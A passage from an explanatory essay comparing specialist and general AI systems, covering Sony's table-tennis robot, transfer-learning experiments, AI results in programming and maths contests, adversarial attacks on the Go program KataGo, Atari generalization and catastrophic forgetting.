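The arm can't follow commands that precisely. At its top speed of 22 metres per second, the racket is up to 12.8 centimetres behind its commanded position, mostly because of a delay of just under 6 milliseconds. A network trained with a simulated arm that followed commands instantly would miss the ball. But the delay is predictable, so the engineers fitted a small model of each joint, including its delay, and put these models into the simulator. They tested the models on 62 seconds of real play that included shots against a human opponent.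 The average error at the racket was about 0.056 centimetres in position and 0.0009 radians in angle, well within both targets.

One joint, J3, had a maximum error of 0.0087 radians, nearly three times the target for the racket's angle. The control network can correct some of this error in the next few milliseconds, but not if it happens just as the racket meets the ball.

The simulation must also model the ball. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) describes equations for the ball's flight and its contact with the table and racket, with learned corrections added to each. The control network trains entirely in this simulation. During training, a second network, called a critic, helps it improve by estimating how much reward will follow. The critic receives the exact state of the simulated ball, while the control network receives only the kind of readings it will have in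 a real match. The critic isn't needed after training, so the control network can stay small, at about 4.5 million parameters.

During a match, Ace corrects its movements with a delay of 20.2 milliseconds from sensing to action, compared with about 230 milliseconds for elite players (Sony AI, *Inside Project Ace*, 2026). Its cameras measure the ball's position 200 times a second. During a quarter-second flight, they provide about 50 readings, while a person has time for roughly one reaction.

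When stronger opponents hit harder smashes, the engineers found an error that had not shown up in the earlier data. Their model overestimated air resistance, so real shots flew further than simulated ones. For a flat shot at 20 metres per second, with a typical value for the ball's drag, overestimating drag by 10% moves the predicted landing point by about 4 centimetres over 3 metres. Sony AI used match data to improve the models and trained Ace on the professionals' shots. It also varied the simulated ball toss so that serves would work despite small differences between simulation and reality.

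In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite amateurs. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that it won only one of seven games against two professionals. Its results from February to April 2026 were much better, though the improvement came from stronger motors, a lighter base, larger networks and faster ball detection as well as better models.

| Professional opponent | Best world ranking | Ace's win rate | External umpires |
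|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | yes |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | yes |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75%, then 100% | no |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | no |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | yes |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | no |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | yes |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | no |

On Sony AI's list, therefore, Ace beat seven of eight professionals at least once, while Mukai and colleagues count eight of nine. The counts would match if Mukai and colleagues counted Shiomi's two sessions as two opponents. Each win rate comes from at most a handful of short matches against people who had never played Ace before. Four of the listed games ended 11–10, so the format apparently differed slightly from international rules, which require a two-point lead.

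These results put Ace at a professional level, but not a superhuman one. Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist in the team event, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Mukai and colleagues think Ace could beat the world's best male player with more match data and training, but that top players may adapt to it. Sony AI acknowledges that Ace can't yet match the professionals' most extreme spin.

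Humanoid robots have a harder job because they must keep their balance while they play. *HITTER* (2025) combined a program that predicts the ball's path with a learned whole-body controller, and its robot rallied with people for up to 106 shots. A long rally mainly tests consistency, though, because both sides are trying to keep it going. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, the table-tennis robots relied on ten motion-capture cameras around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

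SlashGear reports that a humanoid robot finished the Beijing half-marathon in 2026 in less than the human record time. That is superhuman performance on a stated task, but a clock provides the score, no opponent tries to exploit the robot's weaknesses, and motors don't get tired.

### Folding laundry in an unfamiliar home

Folding a shirt looks much easier than returning a smash, and speed hardly matters. Physical Intelligence reported in late 2025 that a robot running its model π*0.6 had folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. That run doesn't show how often a robot would succeed across many homes, or how its performance compares with a person's.

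Measured success rates on household work are still low. In the 2026 test of simulated chores, even the bank of policies completed only about 41% of its attempts. That figure covers chores in general, in simulated homes, so it is only a rough guide to how well a robot would fold clothes in a real home.

Scoring the result is not the main obstacle to learning a task like folding shirts. People mostly agree at a glance on whether a shirt is neatly folded, and a network could learn to grade photographs of folded shirts. The grades would sometimes be wrong, since a crumpled sleeve may be hidden underneath, but a developer could tolerate these errors.

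Robots learning to handle clothes lack a simulator that is accurate and takes little compute to run. Nine numbers are enough to describe a table-tennis ball's position, velocity and spin. A fairly coarse shirt model made of 1,000 points needs 6,000 numbers for the points' positions and velocities alone, and it also has to predict how the layers of cloth slide, stick and catch on each other. The robot's cameras capture only the top layer, so even a perfect model would start from a partly unknown state.

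Practising with real shirts avoids the errors of simulation but takes far longer. At two minutes a shirt, one robot would need almost four years of continuous work to make a million attempts. A hundred robots could do it in two weeks, but someone would have to pay for them and deal with jams and dropped clothes. The attempts would also have to cover enough different homes. Swift needed less than a minute of flight data because it would race on the same track, but a laundry robot's next home will have different clothes, lighting and furniture, so measurements from the last one may not apply.

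## When broad training beats narrow training

When practice on a task is slow, as it is with folding real shirts, a system can make up for some of the missing data by learning from other tasks. Broad training can also help when data for the task are unlimited. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes a task that small neural networks failed to learn when trained on it alone, but usually learned when easier tasks were mixed in.

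### Learning the parts before the whole

The task is to compute parity, which is 1 if a group of binary digits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each input is a string of control digits followed by task digits. Each control digit stands for a fixed group of positions among the task digits, but the network isn't told which positions. It has to output the parity of all the task digits in the groups whose control digits are 1.

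Suppose there are two control digits and six task digits. The first control digit stands for positions 1 and 4, and the second for positions 2 and 5. If the task digits are 101110, the right answers are:

| Control digits | Positions that count | Digits there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 2, 5 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The task with both control digits on is a composite of the other two. A network that has the answers 0 and 1 for those tasks only needs to compute the parity of the answers.

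In the main experiment, Michaud and colleagues used four control digits and 64 task digits. Each of the four component tasks depended on four task digits, and the composite task depended on all 16. Of 40 networks trained only on the composite task, none learned it within two billion samples. When they added the four component tasks in equal proportion, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task, usually within 200 million samples, of which only a fifth were composite.

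The composite task is hard to learn directly because an almost correct rule does no better than guessing. A network that uses 15 of the 16 right positions is correct exactly half the time, since the missing digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so training has almost no partial success to build on. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The component tasks let the network find each group of four separately and then combine the results.

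A network with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) can compute the component parities in the first and combine them in the second. With one hidden layer, only 19 of 40 networks learned the composite task, and they took much longer. Even these did better than the networks trained on the composite task alone, so computing in two stages can't be the whole explanation.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that something similar may help explain why large general models are so good at many narrow tasks. But they warn that their task is fairly contrived and that they don't know whether real tasks show such strong effects. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a large body of text.

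Learning the parity is hard partly because of the way neural networks train. A programmer who knew that the rule was a parity could solve the problem easily by treating each example as an equation with 64 unknowns, and about 70 examples would almost always be enough to find the right positions. Broad training here takes the place of an assumption that the designer of a specialist could have built in, and it is most useful when nobody knows what to assume.

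### What broad training is worth in task data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the benefit of broad training for a more realistic task, predicting code in the programming language Python. Some of their networks started from random values. Others had first trained on English text, a stage called pretraining. The researchers then worked out how much more Python a network of the same size would have needed, starting from random values, to do as well as the pretrained one. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

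$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the amount of Python the network trained on, in characters, $N$ is its number of parameters, and $D_T$ is the extra Python that pretraining was worth. For pretraining on English, $k$ is 19,000, $\alpha$ is 0.18 and $\beta$ is 0.38. For a network with 40 million parameters, the formula gives:

| Python used in training | Extra Python that pretraining is worth | Ratio |
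|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 142 million | 475 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 |

The formula is only a rough fit, and the first ratio in the experiment was about 1,000. But the relative value of pretraining clearly falls as the amount of Python grows. It falls quickly, because a hundred times as much Python makes pretraining worth only 2.3 times as many extra characters.

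Pretraining can even hurt performance when there is plenty of data for the new task. Networks with a million parameters trained on more than 100 million characters of Python did better when they started from random values instead of pretrained ones. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the pretrained parameters seem to adapt less well to the new task. They say larger networks or better training settings might avoid it.

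Pretraining helps more if it resembles the task. Replacing half of the English with code in other programming languages raised the value of pretraining for the network in the first row from 142 million characters to 546 million. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits similar formulas and estimates how much unlimited pretraining could help. A developer can use such estimates to decide whether to collect more task data or pretrain for longer.

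These results fit the pattern in chess, where self-play provides as many games as the available compute allows and a broad start adds little. However, Hernandez and colleagues tested only one type of network on one programming language, Python, and did not test reinforcement learning. Their networks also trained only on Python after pretraining, so the formula measures the benefit of starting broad but can't show whether a system should stay broad.

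### Why programming contests suit general models

In a programming contest, competitors read a problem in ordinary language and write a program that solves it. The judges run each program on hidden tests, with limits on time and memory. Scoring is automatic, as in chess, but practice material is much scarcer. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) gathered 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and from practice websites. For reinforcement learning, they kept the 3,219 that a computer could score quickly and reliably, whereas AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess.

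A system that writes contest programs also needs some ability before it can learn from rewards. In self-play, two players who move at random still produce wins and losses, so AlphaZero could start from random parameters. A network that outputs random characters will almost never write a working program, so all its attempts get a reward of zero. Broad training on text and code gives the network enough skill to write its first working programs.

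Ficek and colleagues made 16 attempts at each problem during training, and a problem was useful only if some attempts succeeded and others failed. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt, at least one of 16 attempts succeeds only 15% of the time. With a 10% chance, this rises to 81%.

### From hand-built strategies to o3

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual contest for school students. It has six problems, each worth up to 100 points and divided into subtasks, and competitors may submit up to 50 programs per problem. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI's systems did on the 2024 problems.

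OpenAI started from o1, a general language model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It gave o1 more reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems and called the result o1-ioi. Engineers then designed a strategy for the contest, in which o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for every subtask, as well as test inputs to run them on. The system grouped programs that gave the same outputs, scored the groups, and submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

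In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing 50 programs at random would have given 156 points on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. So o1-ioi generated many good programs, but its selection strategy often failed to pick them.

OpenAI later tested its general model o3 on the same problems, though not in the live contest. o3 scored 396 points with 50 submissions per problem, enough for gold. The selection rule was much simpler. OpenAI generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, for instance by writing a slow program that was easy to get right and comparing its outputs with those of a faster one.

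Simulated contests from the website Codeforces show how much each change contributed:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a general model without this kind of reasoning | 808 |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra training on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, with the full hand-built strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Extra programming practice raised o1's rating by 134 points, and the hand-written strategy added another 407. The general model o3 scored 510 points higher still. This is good evidence that a model can learn strategies that engineers used to write by hand. It is weaker evidence that broad training beats narrow training, because o1-ioi and o3 both started from broad training, and o3 had much more reinforcement learning, which may have included a lot of programming.

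### General models pass the best competitors

General models improved quickly in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that an OpenAI system would have placed sixth among the 330 contestants at that year's IOI. At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams have five hours to solve 12 problems, OpenAI's system solved all 12 and the best human team solved 11.

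In a statement quoted by Simon Willison, OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad says the company used general-purpose reasoning models and trained none of them specifically for the ICPC. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems. An experimental model solved the last one on the ninth submission and chose which answers to submit. Rohaninejad's statement rules out a model built for that one contest, but not heavy training on contest problems in general.

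The Japanese company AtCoder invites 12 of the world's best competitors to each division of its annual finals. In the heuristic division, competitors work on an open-ended problem that nobody is expected to solve perfectly, and the best score wins. A custom OpenAI model came second there in 2025. Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, won by about 9.5%, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions*. Between the 2025 and 2026 finals, an agent that Sakana AI built from several companies' general models beat 804 people in one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests.

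OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026. In the algorithm division, where answers must be exactly right, its system solved all five problems and scored the maximum 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists problems A to E as worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. No person solved C or E, so the best human must have solved A, B and D.

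Some problems in the seven-hour contest were hard for the system. It needed about three hours for problem D. 안 (Ahn) reports in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, an article for the Korean broadcaster SBS, that it solved problem E after nearly six hours and five wrong attempts. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program that let it use more computing power during the contest.

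The organizers of the heuristic division had chosen a problem meant to favour people, but the system scored about seven times as much as the best person, according to Ahn. Score ratios are hard to interpret in such a contest. Dębiak told Understanding AI (*An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026) that people would probably need at least a few more days to match the result, but stressed that he was guessing.

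One contest with five problems is a small sample, and OpenAI sponsored the event. Still, the results are superhuman for the tasks and conditions tested, and they count against the claim that specialist systems always reach superhuman skill first. Earlier systems built for programming contests had fallen well short of that level. DeepMind's AlphaCode 2, which generated up to a million programs per problem, reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces.

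The IOI of August 2026 provided more mixed evidence on specialization. Ficek and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA further trained the company's general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, on solutions to contest problems. The resulting model, Ultra-CC, scored 535.4 points, compared with 498.27 for the best contestant. It worked on each problem in five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote 200 programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used their scores to write better ones. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 programs.

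The contest's organizers did not supervise this run or include it in their rankings. Ultra-CC had the same time and submission limits as the students, but it used up to 760 of NVIDIA's processors at once. Five later runs with a standard version of the procedure averaged 521.7 points. The lowest score was 495.0, so the system could have finished just behind the best contestant.

### Mathematics moved the same way

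In mathematics, a specialized system was ahead in 2024. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It used AlphaZero's reinforcement learning method, with the proof checker determining whether each attempt succeeded. AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

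AlphaProof contained a pretrained language model, so it didn't start out narrow. DeepMind also used a version of its general model Gemini to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into formal statements for practice. Without this translation, AlphaProof would have had far fewer problems to learn from.

In 2025, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit of four and a half hours per session. Several students earned full marks, so the models' performance was not superhuman. Google had trained its model further on mathematical reasoning and given it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on IMO problems.

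The next advance was on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. When the research organization Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had removed or corrected many faulty problems in between. They also don't show how Astra compares with the best mathematicians.

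Palazzolo reports in *How OpenAI Beat Math* that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 research papers with solutions created by AI. Mathematicians will need time to find out how many are correct and important.

General models overtook AlphaProof's 2024 result within a year, and with less time per problem. But the problems were different, and the general models' developers had access to another year of improvements in chips and training methods. A new AlphaProof with the same resources might have done just as well.

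### Breadth, focus and computing power

These successes combine three possible causes. The winning models had trained on a very wide range of material, they had practised heavily on code and mathematics that a computer could score, and they used a lot of computing power for each answer. Ficek and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for separating these causes, because they tested several models on the IOI problems of 2025:

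| Model | Extra contest training | One attempt per problem | 50 submissions over five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | none | 130 | not reported |
| Nano-CC | three passes through 1.2 million solutions, then reinforcement learning | 291 | 468 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | none | 273 | not reported |
| Ultra-CC | one pass through 478,000 solutions | 304 | 502 |
| GLM-5.2, another company's general model | none by this team | 396 | not reported |

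Focused training more than doubled Nano's score, and Nano-CC beat the general version of Ultra, which has about 18 times as many parameters. The advantage remained when each model had 200 attempts per problem and kept its best result on every subtask, with Nano scoring 272 and Nano-CC 461.

But a strong general model could do better without this focus. GLM-5.2 scored 92 points more than Ultra-CC in single attempts. For the 2026 contest, Ficek and colleagues used GLM-5.2 to write the training solutions, which raised Ultra-CC's score to 356, still 40 points below GLM-5.2's. These results are not clear evidence that broad training is better, because a model that learns by copying solutions rarely surpasses the model that wrote them, and GLM-5.2 has almost certainly had a lot of programming practice too.

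Computing power during the contest contributed at least as much as narrow training did. The five rounds added 177 points to Nano-CC's score and 198 to Ultra-CC's, whereas contest training had added 161 and 31. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached the 2025 gold threshold of 438 points with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. The model scored only about 244 points with one attempt per problem, and they made up the difference by generating many programs and choosing well among them.

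As in chess, isolating the effect of breadth would take a controlled comparison. Two large models would have the same size, total computing power and contest problems, but only one would also learn history, law and cooking. Hernandez and colleagues made a small version of this comparison, but they did not hold total computing power fixed, since their pretrained networks had already used a lot of it training on English.

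The contests show that a broadly trained model can beat the best people, but not that knowing history or cooking helps it write programs. General models get the largest budgets because companies can sell them for many purposes, so a programming specialist with equal resources may never have been built.

### The bitter lesson and the case for focus

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods that can make use of more computing power are the most effective in the long run. Researchers tend to build in what they know about a task because it helps in the short term. But as computing power gets cheaper, methods that learn or search on a larger scale eventually overtake methods that rely on this built-in knowledge. Sutton concluded that developers should build in only the methods for making discoveries,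 not what people have already discovered.

The move from o1-ioi to o3 fits this pattern well, since o3 learned its own way of testing programs and did better than o1-ioi, which used a strategy designed by engineers. The 2026 IOI run is less clear. Special adjustments for the live contest made no measurable difference, since the score fell within the range of the standard runs. But people had also designed the standard procedure, with its five rounds and its rules for picking programs, and it added nearly 200 points on the 2025 problems.

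Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson but deny that it counts against specialists. They distinguish needing less knowledge about a domain from needing less focus on it. In their view, as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins.

A general training method doesn't have to produce a general network. AlphaZero used a general method to train a separate network for each game. Sutton argues for that kind of method, but his argument doesn't imply that one network should learn every task.

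Whether focus keeps its value is a separate, empirical question. Contest training added 161 points to the small NVIDIA model and 31 to the large one. Focus may matter less for stronger models, but the large model also had much less contest training and no reinforcement learning. Goldfeder and colleagues can fairly point out that all the winning models concentrated on code and mathematics for part of their training. Their stronger prediction, that a system with many tasks will lose to a specialist, has so far failed in programming contests. It may hold up better for tasks as different as proteins and laundry, which have much less in common than programming and mathematics do.

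## What a specialist gives up outside its task

Concentrating on one task has a cost that scores on the task don't reveal. Training lowers a network's average loss over the situations it meets:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_s p(s)\,\ell_\theta(s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is how often situation $s$ comes up in training, and $\ell_\theta(s)$ is the network's loss in that situation. If a situation never comes up, it adds nothing to the gradient, and the network's behaviour there is a side effect of what it learned from other situations. Rare situations have almost as little influence. If a Go program mishandles a pattern of stones that arises in one game in 100,000, fixing the fault would raise its average score by at most 0.00001 points per game.

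A specialist often performs well on cases it wasn't trained on. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained solved thousands of puzzles it had never seen. But training doesn't guarantee this, and an opponent can search for cases where the specialist fails.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, a program that learned by self-play, is far stronger than any human professional in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

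The adversary played against a copy of KataGo with fixed parameters and learned only from its own moves. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program such as AlphaZero predicts its opponent's replies with its own network. Training began against a weak, early version of KataGo that did no search. The researchers then moved on to later versions and gave them more and more search.

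The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against premature passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, it produced a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting the researchers consider much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million simulations per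 move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. Its 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds, by the Elo formula, to a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, but KataGo would easily beat those amateurs. No set of ratings can fit all three results, because they form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

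A person can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's flaw. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either. People using the same strategy have since beaten both, as well as other leading programs.

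### How far retraining helped

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the cyclic attack under way. The project page *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a network from May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games, even without search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against that network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

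*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later networks from this programme and two other defences. The first ran for nine rounds, and in each round an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly instead of building up from local patterns. The researchers trained new attackers against each defence. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

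| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same network | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on cyclic positions, to May 2024 | cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
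| The same network | cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same network | the same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining clearly helped, especially when the defender could search more. After retraining, attacks took more computing power to find, and defending against any one fixed attack required little. But each time, further training produced an attack that worked, often with a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defender.

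The transformer's failure suggests that convolutional networks aren't the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined both types of network, and Tseng and colleagues describe the result as more robust but still vulnerable. KataGo's training run had moved to transformers by September 2026. That change may make the program stronger, but the earlier experiment gives little reason to expect transformers alone to remove the weakness.

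A comment in the forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities. KataGo might have one or two bugs that more training could fix, or new exploits might keep appearing however many problems its developers fix. Most of the new attacks were again cyclic, which favours the first possibility. But training on many examples of rings didn't teach the networks to handle slightly different ones, even though people find both about equally easy, and the gift attack doesn't use a ring.

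### Superhuman against which opponents?

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he received a two-stone handicap and wasn't confident of beating KataGo consistently even with it. Before the match, he said that winning an even game against AI was currently impossible, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

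The world's best player needed a two-stone handicap against KataGo, while Pelrine could give it nine stones and still win. KataGo is superhuman against people who try to win by playing good Go, but the version Pelrine faced was not superhuman against someone who knew the trick. Anyone who claims that a program has superhuman skill in a game therefore has to state the opponents as well as the time limit and hardware.

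Average results can hide such a weakness for years. Suppose a program wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against those who know the exploit. If one opponent in a hundred knows it, the program still wins 98.9% overall. As more opponents learn the exploit, its win rate falls toward 3%, even though the program and the rules of Go have not changed.

According to the title of the forum discussion, no Go program is superhuman. That claim is too strong if the standard is average performance and more reasonable if it is worst-case performance, though human champions have weaknesses too. But a person who loses a ring of stones will watch for rings in the next game, while a network that is no longer being trained can keep losing the same way.

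Tseng and colleagues point out that image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs designed by an attacker, so these defeats don't show that general systems are more robust. But training on other tasks can't explain why a program trained only on Go fails at Go, so narrowness alone doesn't ensure reliability, even within the task's own rules.

### Small changes to a familiar game

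Cyclic attacks exploit a weakness that took a lot of computing power to find, but a specialist can also fail after changes that nobody picked in order to make it fail. Witty, Lee and colleagues studied this in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves around a grid, avoiding five enemies, and earns points the first time it crosses each line segment.

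The researchers built a copy of the game that they could alter and trained an agent on the standard version. They then made five kinds of change to the game before play began. To check how hard the altered games were, they also trained a separate agent on each. The table gives each separate agent's score as a share of the original agent's score in the standard game.

| Change | Score after training on the changed game |
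|---|---|
| Add one line segment | 94% |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Fill in one to four segments | 77% |
| Start the player somewhere else | 90% |

In one example, filling in a single segment cut the original agent's reward to about a tenth, even though it left less of the level to complete. With segments filled in or a new starting point, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without crossing a single segment. Agents trained on those versions did well, so the versions weren't unusually hard. Removing enemies is a less clear test, because even an agent trained without them scored only 14%.

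Varying the agent's practice by starting every training game with 50 random actions nearly doubled its score on all five kinds of change. Longer training on the standard game slightly reduced the agent's ability to handle altered ones.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) compared agents with people on 15 Atari games, which they altered in ways that mostly made them easier. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. More than 120 people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. They scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents tested, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them.

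An agent can play *Pong* well for the wrong reason. The computer-controlled paddle follows the ball, so an agent can infer the ball's position from the paddle's. If the paddle stops moving while the ball approaches the agent, the agent misses shots it would normally return.

Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results overstate the effect of a typical change. On a broader set of altered games, IMPALA still scored above expert human players on average. A specialist can therefore lose much of its skill when the game changes and still be superhuman if it started with a large enough lead.

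### Forgetting after fine-tuning

A developer can also make a specialist by fine-tuning a general model, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples. The model then often gets worse at other tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This has the same cause as interference, but during fine-tuning the other tasks contribute no gradient to counteract the damage.

In the earlier chess and translation example, a step of 0.1 on chess alone lowers the chess loss by 0.1 but raises the translation loss by 0.3, whereas joint training lowered the translation loss.

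*Retaining by Doing* (2025) measures forgetting as the average drop in accuracy over $M$ tasks that were not the target of the training:

$$\Delta_d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(A_j^{\text{before}} - A_j^{\text{after}}\right)$$

If accuracy falls from 70% to 66% on one such task, stays at 60% on a second and falls from 50% to 42% on a third, the average drop is 4 points, but the drop on the third task is 8 points.

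The amount of forgetting varies a lot. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a 2025 study by Luo and colleagues in which fine-tuning reduced performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by about 10%, and another study with a drop of about 2%. Some of the lost ability may still be in the model. The explanations the paper lists include that a fine-tuned model gets worse at following instructions or misidentifies its task.

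How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. For *RL's Razor* (2025), researchers fine-tuned dozens of models with different settings, some by copying example answers and others by reinforcement learning. They compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old skills, and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from copying answers came with sharp losses in other skills.

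In an experiment on science questions with a small language model, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal structure but learned the new task more slowly.

*Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) groups the other remedies into four families:

- **Replay** mixes old examples with the new ones. If old examples make up a fifth of the training, the developer needs 25% more training to cover the same new material. The original data may also be unavailable, in which case the model can generate substitutes.
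- **Regularization** penalises changes that could damage old skills, but this can also limit how much the model learns.
- **Gradient methods** alter updates that conflict with earlier tasks, much as Yu and colleagues do in joint training, but they also need some record of those tasks.
- **Architectural methods** give the new task its own parameters, at the same cost in memory and routing as a mixture-of-experts model.

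Choosing better training settings may achieve much of the same effect. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which a model learns from demonstrations while training on its own answers. Self-distillation had seemed to cause much less forgetting, but ordinary fine-tuning became highly competitive when the researchers chose settings for retention as well as for gains on the new task. When they chose settings only for the highest score on the new task, both methods caused severe forgetting. Developers who want the best possible specialist are likely to do the same, though the forgetting may do no harm if they never use the model for anything else.

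### General models on unfamiliar games

General models can attempt tasks they weren't built for. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small interactive games that are new to the player and come without instructions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the games require exploration, planning and memory, and that players must work out the goal themselves. AlphaZero's chess network couldn't play them, because its outputs represent only chess moves.

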